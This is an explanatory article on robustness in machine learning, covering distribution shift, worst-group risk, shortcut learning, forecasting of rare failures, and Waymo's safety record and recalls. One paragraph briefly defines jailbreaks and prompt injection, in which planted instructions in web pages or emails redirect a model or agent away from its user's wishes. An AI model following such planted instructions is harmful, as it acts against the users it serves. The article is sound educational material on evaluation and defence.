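# Robustness in machine learning: how learned systems behave under unexpected inputs, rare cases and attack

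## What does it mean for a learned system to be robust?

In machine learning, robustness is how well a stated property of a system holds up under a stated range of disturbances. The property is usually correct output, and the disturbances can range from rain on a camera lens to a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. People study robustness because learned systems often do very well in testing and then badly in use. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) give the example of a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

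### How a model learns

A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which a computer sets from examples. For example, a road-sign classifier in a car takes a photograph as input and outputs a label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Its developers collect thousands of correctly labelled photographs, called the training data. They also choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Training makes many small adjustments to the parameters to reduce the average loss on the training data. Most such classifiers are neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of simple arithmetic.

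A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a model will do well on new inputs, since a large network can fit even random noise perfectly. Developers therefore hold back some labelled photographs. They use one batch, the validation set, to choose between candidate models. They keep another, the test set, until the end to estimate how often the finished model will be wrong. A model's average-case accuracy is the share of correct answers it gives on inputs from the same source as the training data.

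That estimate assumes that training photographs, test photographs and future photographs are all drawn independently from one distribution, meaning a description of how often each kind of input occurs. Statisticians abbreviate this assumption to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. If it holds and one training photograph in five hundred shows snow, then about one in five hundred future photographs should too. Developers usually split a single collection at random, which makes the test set resemble the training set but doesn't make either set resemble what the system will encounter on the road. Freiesleben and Grote add that checking the assumption statistically for data as complex as images takes vast amounts of data and computation, so in practice people defend it using their knowledge of the field.

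The gap can be large even when very little has changed. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested three leading systems on the night-time videos from Indian roads that had supplied the still images for a standard test of sign recognition. The camera, routes and scenes were the same, but the still-image test left out frames with severe glare or motion blur, while the video test kept every frame. The systems scored between 20 and 30 points lower on the videos on a standard detection measure, and the one that had done best on the still images fell from 94.5 to 65.7.

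### Shifted conditions, edge cases and attacks

Glare, blur and snow are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If a sign classifier is trained on photographs from a warm region and then used in a snowy one, its inputs will include signs half covered in snow. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), ordinary sign classifiers did well in light snow, but their accuracy dropped by nearly 40% in heavy snow.

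An edge case is a rare but legitimate situation that training and testing covered barely or not at all. The research survey *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2025) mentions Tesla's driving software mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. For the sign classifier, an edge case might be a hand-painted speed limit at a roadworks, or a kind of sign that is missing from its list of labels. The difference between an edge case and a shift is one of degree, since a snow-covered sign is rare for a car in Seville but common in winter for a car in Oslo.

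In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the disturbance. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which four networks classified a real speed-limit sign, altered by the researchers, from four distances. The ordinary versions of the networks were right in 6 of 16 cases, and versions with more robust training were right in 12. Unlike snow, an attacker can search for a classifier's weak points and present an input every time that would almost never occur by chance. A claim about attacks therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and may change.

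All of this also applies to language models, networks that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of text called the prompt. People now use them to answer questions and write software. A question in an unfamiliar dialect is an example of a shift. One kind of attack, a jailbreak, is an input that makes a language model give help its developer trained or built it to refuse. In another, called prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of its user's wishes. Prompt injection is most serious for agents, models that take actions over many steps using tools such as a browser, because it can make them take wrong actions rather than just produce wrong text.

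### Where the term comes from

The word "robust" was in use before research on robust machine learning began. In statistics, Peter Huber began in the 1960s to develop methods that give sound estimates even when some data points are far off or the assumed model is slightly wrong. The median is a familiar example, because one absurd value barely moves it. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) traces similar work in operations research, which began in the 1950s and had its heyday in the 1990s. There, planners look for the decision whose worst outcome over a set of possible circumstances is still acceptable. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems duplicated parts so that one could fail, and deliberately injected faults to see how the systems responded. The concern with attackers came largely from spam. In January 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed a conference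 at MIT that a person could use one learning spam filter to defeat another. About ten years later Christian Szegedy and others found that small deliberate changes to the input could also fool deep neural networks, which have many layers, and much of the modern research on robustness grew out of that discovery.

### From a general idea to a testable claim

The 1990 software engineering glossary of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines robustness as the degree to which a system or component functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. This definition works well for a form that expects a date and receives a name, but less well for a classifier of road signs. A photograph of a snowy stop sign is a valid input, and no one has written down which arrangements of pixels count as a stop sign, so there is no specification for judging whether the classifier functions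 correctly.

Machine learning researchers then produced so many definitions of their own that Tocchetti and colleagues, in their survey, called the notion "ill-defined". Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, start from a common definition, a model's capacity to keep its predictive performance stable when the input data vary. They find this too loose to test because it doesn't specify which variations count or how stable the performance must be. Under their refined version, a deployed model is robust if variations within a specified domain do not push its performance below a permitted level.

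Both versions draw on Freiesleben and Grote, whose own definition is the most general. A claim of robustness, on their account, has to name four things:

- the target, which is what should stay stable;
- the modifier, which is what varies;
- the domain, which is the range over which it varies;
- the tolerance, which is how much change in the target is acceptable.

In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α if, for every m in D,

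d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here d measures the difference between the target before and after someone sets the modifier to m. The claim is about what would happen under each such change, whether or not anyone makes it. It is demanding because it covers every condition in the domain, so one bad condition defeats it, however unlikely that condition is. A forecast of expected performance would weight the same condition by its probability, so the condition might barely affect the forecast.

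For the sign classifier, the blanks might be filled in as follows. The figures are only illustrative.

| | Snow | Unusual signs | Altered signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Share of signs with the right label | Share of signs with the right label or a warning to the driver | Share of stop signs with the label "stop" |
| Modifier | Amount of snowfall | Type and make of sign | Surface of the sign |
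| Domain | From none to heavy, by day and night, on main roads | Every sign in the national catalogue, including temporary ones | Changes to at most a tenth of the surface, by someone without access to the model |
| Tolerance | 2 points below clear weather | 5 points below common signs | 1 point below unaltered signs |

The tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would set it much lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters email from fraudulent academic publishers.

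The target of robustness, meaning the property a system should maintain, needs careful choice. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", and compares a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should let nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. A shop may accept false alarms as long as the system catches most thieves. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. Stability can also be the wrong thing to measure. Mishra and colleagues track how often a system keeps the same label for a sign from frame to frame, and they warn that a system that gives the same wrong label in every frame scores 100%.

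A definition that only compares performance before and after a disturbance has a related weakness, because it can count a consistently poor system as robust. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a simple score, accuracy under the disturbance divided by accuracy without it. One of the systems in the Indian road test went from 89.7% accuracy on stills to 72.9% on video, which gives 0.81. A classifier that was right half the time in sunshine and half the time in snow would score a perfect 1. Freiesleben and Grote answer that the analysis only makes sense once a model performs well under its original conditions. In their tutorial on wireless systems, Wang and colleagues instead define robustness as requiring both a small change in performance and an error that stays below a fixed ceiling throughout the domain. The ceiling seems the better choice where safety is at stake, because a classifier that performs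 equally badly in all weather is still dangerous.

A claim of robustness must also make clear whether it concerns a model or the whole product around it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, 28 showed no effect, although some attacks worked every time against particular functions. The overall success rate was under 7%, compared with an average of about 52% in the original papers, which had mostly tested academic models. One likely reason is that once the cars detected a sign, they kept it in memory until they had passed it. A system can therefore be fairly resistant even when its model is weak, and it can fail despite a sound model if its camera or data feed is faulty.

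### Why "robust" alone is incomplete

According to Tamponi and colleagues, the existing international standard on neural networks describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No system can meet that description, because every model performs worse on some distribution of inputs.

A simple robustness requirement can be too strict for any useful classifier to meet. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) considers the rule that a classifier must give the same label to any two images within a certain distance of each other, where that distance is fixed for all images. Suppose that any realistic image can be morphed into any other through realistic images in between. A stop sign can then be morphed into a speed-limit sign in steps shorter than the fixed distance. Under the rule, the label can't change at any step, so the speed-limit sign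 must also be labelled "stop". The only classifiers that always obey the rule therefore give every image the same label. The morphing assumption is open to dispute, but Hornischer proves a broader result without it. Letting the distance vary from image to image avoids the problem, but Hornischer thinks this requirement is too weak and finds a probabilistic version more promising.

Success against one disturbance is also poor evidence of success against another. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, treat robustness as specific to the condition tested. For example, *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance by laser, on data from more than 60 countries. It missed 0.27% of signs in heavy snow, 0.52% in clear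 weather and 0.72% in fog, which degrades both the picture and the laser signal. These rates are low, but they do not show that the system is more robust than the classifiers that failed in heavy snow, because missing a sign is a different error from mislabelling one.

Two language models can hold steady for different reasons. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 paper on how models respond to scepticism about science, compares three models. A Qwen model represented the scepticism in its internal activity and countered it, with similar results across topics. A Mistral model looked just as steady, but only because it barely represented the scepticism, and sustained pressure or a change of topic could destabilise it. A Llama model pushed back on one topic but weakened its rebuttal in some vaccine cases, so a test on a single topic could have passed all three models.

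### Neighbouring terms

Strictly, generalisation means low error on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Freiesleben and Grote regard it as necessary for robustness but insufficient, because it assumes that the distribution doesn't change. Usage varies, however. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a guidance document from the US standards agency that is now being revised, gives "robustness or generalizability" a single definition. Some researchers also speak of out-of-distribution generalisation, which is closer to robustness, but the term is usually used without specifying which distributions the model should handle or how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

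Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A sign classifier that works for ten years in southern California is reliable there, but this is little evidence of how it would perform in snow. Resilience is the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event. A camera that is blinded by low sun for two seconds and then recovers is resilient, though it was not robust to the glare. NIST also includes in resilience the ability to degrade gracefully, so that performance falls gradually and failures stay limited and recoverable. The wireless tutorial by Wang and colleagues illustrates the difference between adaptivity and robustness with driving in fog. A driver who adjusts the fog lights as the fog thickens is adaptive, while one who keeps to a low speed in any fog is robust.

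Security covers protection against unauthorised access and use, including the theft of a model or its training data. Such a theft need not change the system's outputs, so a system can be robust but insecure. Snow can test a system's robustness without posing a security problem. Robustness and security overlap when an attacker tries to change what a system does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets the robustness duty in the European Union's AI Act partly in this sense, as the ability to keep operating as intended when people try to subvert a system's safeguards.

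Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article sets no metrics or thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues want standards for particular sectors to set them, since a hospital scanner and a car camera face different disturbances and different mistakes are acceptable in each.

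## Why does a high average score not show that a system is robust?

A road-sign classifier's test score is an average over every sign in the test set. Common signs make up most of the set, so the score can stay close to 100% even if the classifier mislabels most examples of a rare sign. The score also doesn't measure how the classifier performs in conditions that the test set leaves out. Other measures fill some of these gaps, but which of two models scores better can depend on the measure used.

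### Four measures of risk

All four measures start from the loss, written ℓ(θ; x, y) for a model with parameters θ, an input x and its correct label y. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the model's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Risk summarizes the loss over many inputs.

Average risk is the mean loss over the distribution P that supplied the training data:

average risk = E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

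E_P is a mean in which each case is weighted by how often it occurs under P. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the average risk is the error rate, so a model with 99% average-case accuracy has an average risk of 1%.

For worst-group risk, someone first has to divide the cases into groups, for example by type of sign or by weather. The measure is the mean loss in whichever group has the highest:

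worst-group risk = max over g in G of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here G is the list of groups and E_g is the mean within group g. Group size makes no difference, so a sign that appears once in a thousand photographs counts as much as the most common one.

Developers may also worry about changes that don't follow a short list of groups. They can then choose a set U of distributions near P and take the highest mean loss under any of them:

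worst risk over nearby distributions = max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

U might contain every distribution within a certain distance of P. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn that such a general set can produce an overly pessimistic model, because training guards against distributions that will never occur. They instead let U contain every mixture of known groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, so the measure then equals worst-group risk.

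The last measure suits deliberate attacks. It allows a change to each input separately:

worst risk over input changes = E_P[max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(θ; x′, y)]

B(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the threat model allows, such as all photographs in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. The maximum is now taken inside the mean, so each sign still appears as often as usual, but the attacker picks the most damaging allowed change to it.

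Each worst-case measure covers a particular set of groups, distributions or altered inputs. That set corresponds to the range of conditions in a claim of robustness, so a worst-case figure means little unless its publisher also states how wide the set was.

### A model that is right 99.5% of the time

Suppose a test contains 10,000 signs, and 100 of them are temporary roadworks signs. Model A labels every ordinary sign correctly but only half of the roadworks signs. It is right in 9,950 cases, so its average accuracy is 99.5%, and its worst-group accuracy is 50%. Now suppose the car moves to a city with so much construction that 30% of the signs it passes are roadworks signs. The model hasn't changed, but its average accuracy falls to 85%, because it labels the 70% that are ordinary signs correctly and only half of the rest.

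Model B mislabels 2% of ordinary signs and 10% of roadworks signs. Suppose also that an attacker who may alter each photograph slightly can make A mislabel 20% of all signs and B mislabel 60%. The error rates on the four measures are as follows.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Worst-group risk | 50% | 10% |
| Worst risk if roadworks signs may rise to 30% of cases | 15% | 4.4% |
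| Worst risk if an attacker may alter each photograph slightly | 20% | 60% |

Model A is better on average and under attack, while model B is better on the rare group and after the shift. Their average scores are equal when roadworks signs make up about 4.8% of cases. Choosing sensibly between them requires knowing roughly where the car will drive and whether anyone is likely to attack it.

Worst-group accuracy is also harder to measure precisely. With only 100 roadworks signs in the test, a measured accuracy of 50% could easily be ten points too high or too low, while the margin of error on A's overall average is less than a fifth of a point.

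### The Waterbirds experiment

Sagawa and colleagues found the same reversal in real networks in 2019. They made a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, and trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, most waterbirds had water behind them and most landbirds had land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images, a little over 1%, showed a waterbird on land. A network can do well on such data by relying on the background, which is an example of shortcut learning.

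They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with two methods that give small groups more influence on training. Equal sampling draws training images from each group equally often, so rare images appear far more often than their share of the data. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, which concentrates training on the groups with the worst results. They also tested the methods on identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare, and on deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each cell in the table below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

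| Training method | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0 / 63.7 | 94.9 / 47.8 | 82.8 / 66.4 |
| Equal sampling | 95.1 / 88.0 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 81.2 / 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On Waterbirds, ranking the three methods by average accuracy reverses their ranking by worst-group accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO was 3.5 points less accurate on average but nearly 28 points more accurate in the worst group. Equal sampling did almost as well as group DRO on the two image datasets, but on sentence pairs it was worse than ordinary training by both measures. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it put too much emphasis on the rare group and too little on the others.

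Reweighting alone did not produce these gains. The networks were large enough to fit every training image perfectly, including the 56 rare ones, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and reweighting had little effect. In this condition, an ordinary network classified all the Waterbirds training images correctly but only 60% of the test images in its worst group. On the celebrity photographs, group DRO made no difference.

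Stronger regularisation made group DRO work. Regularisation restricts a network so that it can't fit its training data perfectly, for example by penalising large parameters. With a strong penalty, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6%, while that of ordinary training fell to 21.3%. A network that can't fit all its training data has to get some examples wrong, and if training counts only the average error, getting the smallest group wrong raises it least.

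Group DRO requires someone to name the groups in advance and record which one each training image belongs to. Supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the groups don't have to be exactly right. But developers can't list a kind of situation they haven't thought of, and that includes many edge cases.

### What a clean test record can prove

To look for failures they haven't anticipated, developers can run the system many times and count. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

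(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than about 3/n, a clean run of n trials would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

A model that labelled all 100 roadworks signs in a test correctly could still have an error rate of 3% on such signs. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no other failures, to make the same claim.

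The calculation also assumes that the trials come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use, and that the system stays the same throughout. Three million trials in dry weather give no bound on the failure rate in snow. Strictly speaking, the count starts again after any software update.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

A typical test set for a language model has hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million queries would probably not appear in the test, but would happen thousands of times a day in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the risk of such failures from a small test in which none occurred.

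Jones and colleagues' method relies on a language model's answers being partly random. A model given the same query 1,000 times might refuse 999 times and comply once. A pass-or-fail test with one answer per query would almost certainly record a pass. The researchers instead measure each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single answer contains the unwanted behaviour. This shows how close each query came to producing a failure.

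They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Each probability is first converted to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

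log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. For a deployment of n queries, they forecast that the riskiest query will have the score at which S equals 1/n. For example, with a test of 1,000 queries, they can measure how the probability rises from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%. They use that rise to estimate the probability for the top 0.001%, which is the riskiest query in 100,000.

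Most of the experiments used Claude models from 2024 and queries seeking information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. These forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they give a developer false confidence. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a developer who expects one failure could see ten.

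The total risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

Like the 3/n rule, the forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. The simulated attackers did not adapt their queries to the model's answers, though real attackers may. The largest deployment in the experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the test, so extrapolation to billions of queries remains untested. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful output, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer requires repeated sampling and much more computation. In a smaller trial with repeated sampling, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would succeed more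 than half the time.

### Waymo's average record

Robotaxis show that a system can have a very good average record and still have recurring failures. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with an estimate of what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. On that comparison, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, which works out at about 3 against about 58 over the whole distance.

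These are the company's own figures, but outside research has found similar results. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's figure.

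Even within this record, results vary widely around the average. IIHS found a rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less frequent. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

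The rates of very rare events remain uncertain even at this scale. If a type of crash had never happened in 271 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as about one per hundred million miles under the 3/n rule.

The comparison was also designed to cover only surface streets, not freeways, and to count only crashes. A car that illegally drives past a school bus without hitting anyone therefore doesn't affect the result.

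### Situations the cars kept getting wrong

In a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some of its cars had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then moved off before the lights went out. The software contained a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update that reached most of the fleet in September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it began to treat cars waiting for a school bus as if they were in the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so the miles the fleet had driven on earlier software were poor evidence about the new version.

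Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all the affected cars by November 17, 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, but incidents continued. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children, and its software prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had stopped correctly, so this was a failure of the whole service, not only of its driving software.

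In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. A query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

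A system can detect a hazard and still fail to respond safely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. A test of whether the system could recognise floods would have counted this as a success. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, kept cars away from faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

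Closed freeway lanes have caused the most persistent problem. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles and had installed new software on all of them by June 29.

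In the autumn, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways starting November 11. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and incursions that had recurred despite corrective action. Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, and then suspended freeway driving nationwide.

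Later that month Waymo announced two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo did not yet have a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car lost sight of an officer whose directions it had been following. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on November 6.

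The freeway incidents also show why it is risky to treat a fleet's miles as independent trials. The cars run much the same software, so when one mishandles a closure, others that reach it are likely to mishandle it too. Seven human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks on the same day. A fleet can therefore drive millions of miles without a particular kind of failure and then have several within hours.

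Expansion adds to the difficulty, because robotaxis meet a different mix of situations in new cities and a larger number of rare ones as they drive more miles. A situation that comes up once in ten million miles would have come up about 27 times in Waymo's record to June. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* quotes a Carnegie Mellon expert who expects that "the more they scale, the more edge cases they’ll find."

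People disagree about how much these failures should count against the average. The crash figures are strong evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars reduces injuries on the streets the cars already serve, and nothing in the recalls contradicts that. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, objects that robotaxi companies use claims about saving lives to dismiss recurring problems, and that the public has only the company's word for most fixes. The construction-zone incidents support the second objection, since cars entered closed lanes again within months of a software fix. Keeping the cars off freeways and away from likely floods is more dependable than a software fix because the software doesn't have to handle those situations, but it also limits where and when the service can operate.

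## What happens when the world differs from the training data?

When a learned system is used in conditions unlike its training data, its accuracy may fall by a few percentage points or to the level of random guessing. The size of the drop depends largely on which patterns the model learned to use.

### Shortcuts

Training adjusts a model towards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule a "shortcut" if it works on the training data and on an ordinary test set but fails elsewhere. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well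 on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy dropped to chance, because it had learned positions rather than shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller, so nothing in those pictures favoured shape over either rule.

As in Waterbirds, a network trained on real photographs can rely on the background, such as the grass that cows usually stand on, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Some hospitals had many more pneumonia cases than others, so the network could guess fairly well whether a patient had pneumonia from the hospital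 alone.

Shortcuts are common partly because they are easy to learn. The usual training algorithms tend to find simple functions, and once one simple feature predicts the label, using further evidence reduces the usual loss only slightly.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Sometimes a shortcut is the best rule for the training data. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, so a classifier that ignores the ink will score worse on their photographs. In other cases a sound rule and a shortcut score equally well, and the model learns one or the other almost arbitrarily. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ in other ways.

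They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which determines chance details such as the starting parameters. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection, and varied only the last stage of its training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

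| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary images but differed by several points on some of the altered ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely helped predict its score on altered ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of ObjectNet images.

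D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a medical system that grades photographs of the retina. They compared ten versions that again differed only by chance, and performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. A hospital that installed one of them could not tell from that test whether its version was one of the better ones for its own camera.

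Having many models with nearly equal accuracy can also be useful. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that if one model fails on certain inputs, its operator can switch to another that is just as accurate overall, without retraining. They also show that such a set stays close to optimal under small shifts in the data. Their work mostly concerns decision trees and linear models, with some experiments on simple neural networks.

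### Three kinds of shift

A distribution over inputs x and labels y can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the label. Researchers classify shifts by which of these parts changes.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels doesn't. For example, one hospital may stain its tissue slides a darker purple than another, but the same kinds of cells are cancerous at both.

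A label shift changes how common each class is but not what its members look like. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If 30% of patients have pneumonia, about 79% of its alarms are correct. If only 3% have it, about 22% are correct, even though the model's error rates for sick and healthy patients haven't changed. Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to correct, because someone who knows the new frequencies can adjust the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule.

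In a concept shift, the right label for the same input changes. If doctors widen the definition of a disease, a patient record labeled "healthy" last year may count as a case this year. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) states that many shifts in medicine are of this kind, because clinical procedures and definitions change. A model can't detect such a change from the inputs alone, since they may look the same as before.

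Real changes often combine all three. A new hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and its own rules for recording a diagnosis.

### How researchers measured the damage

For years ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was the main test of image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy was typically 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. The best model scored 83% on the original and 72% on the new one, a drop they equated with losing about five years of progress.

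Recht and colleagues concluded that the models scored lower on the new photographs because these were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models recovered their original scores almost exactly. A small difference in how people selected photographs had therefore been enough to lower scores by more than ten points. Chance could account for only about one point of the drop. If researchers had gradually tuned their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones.

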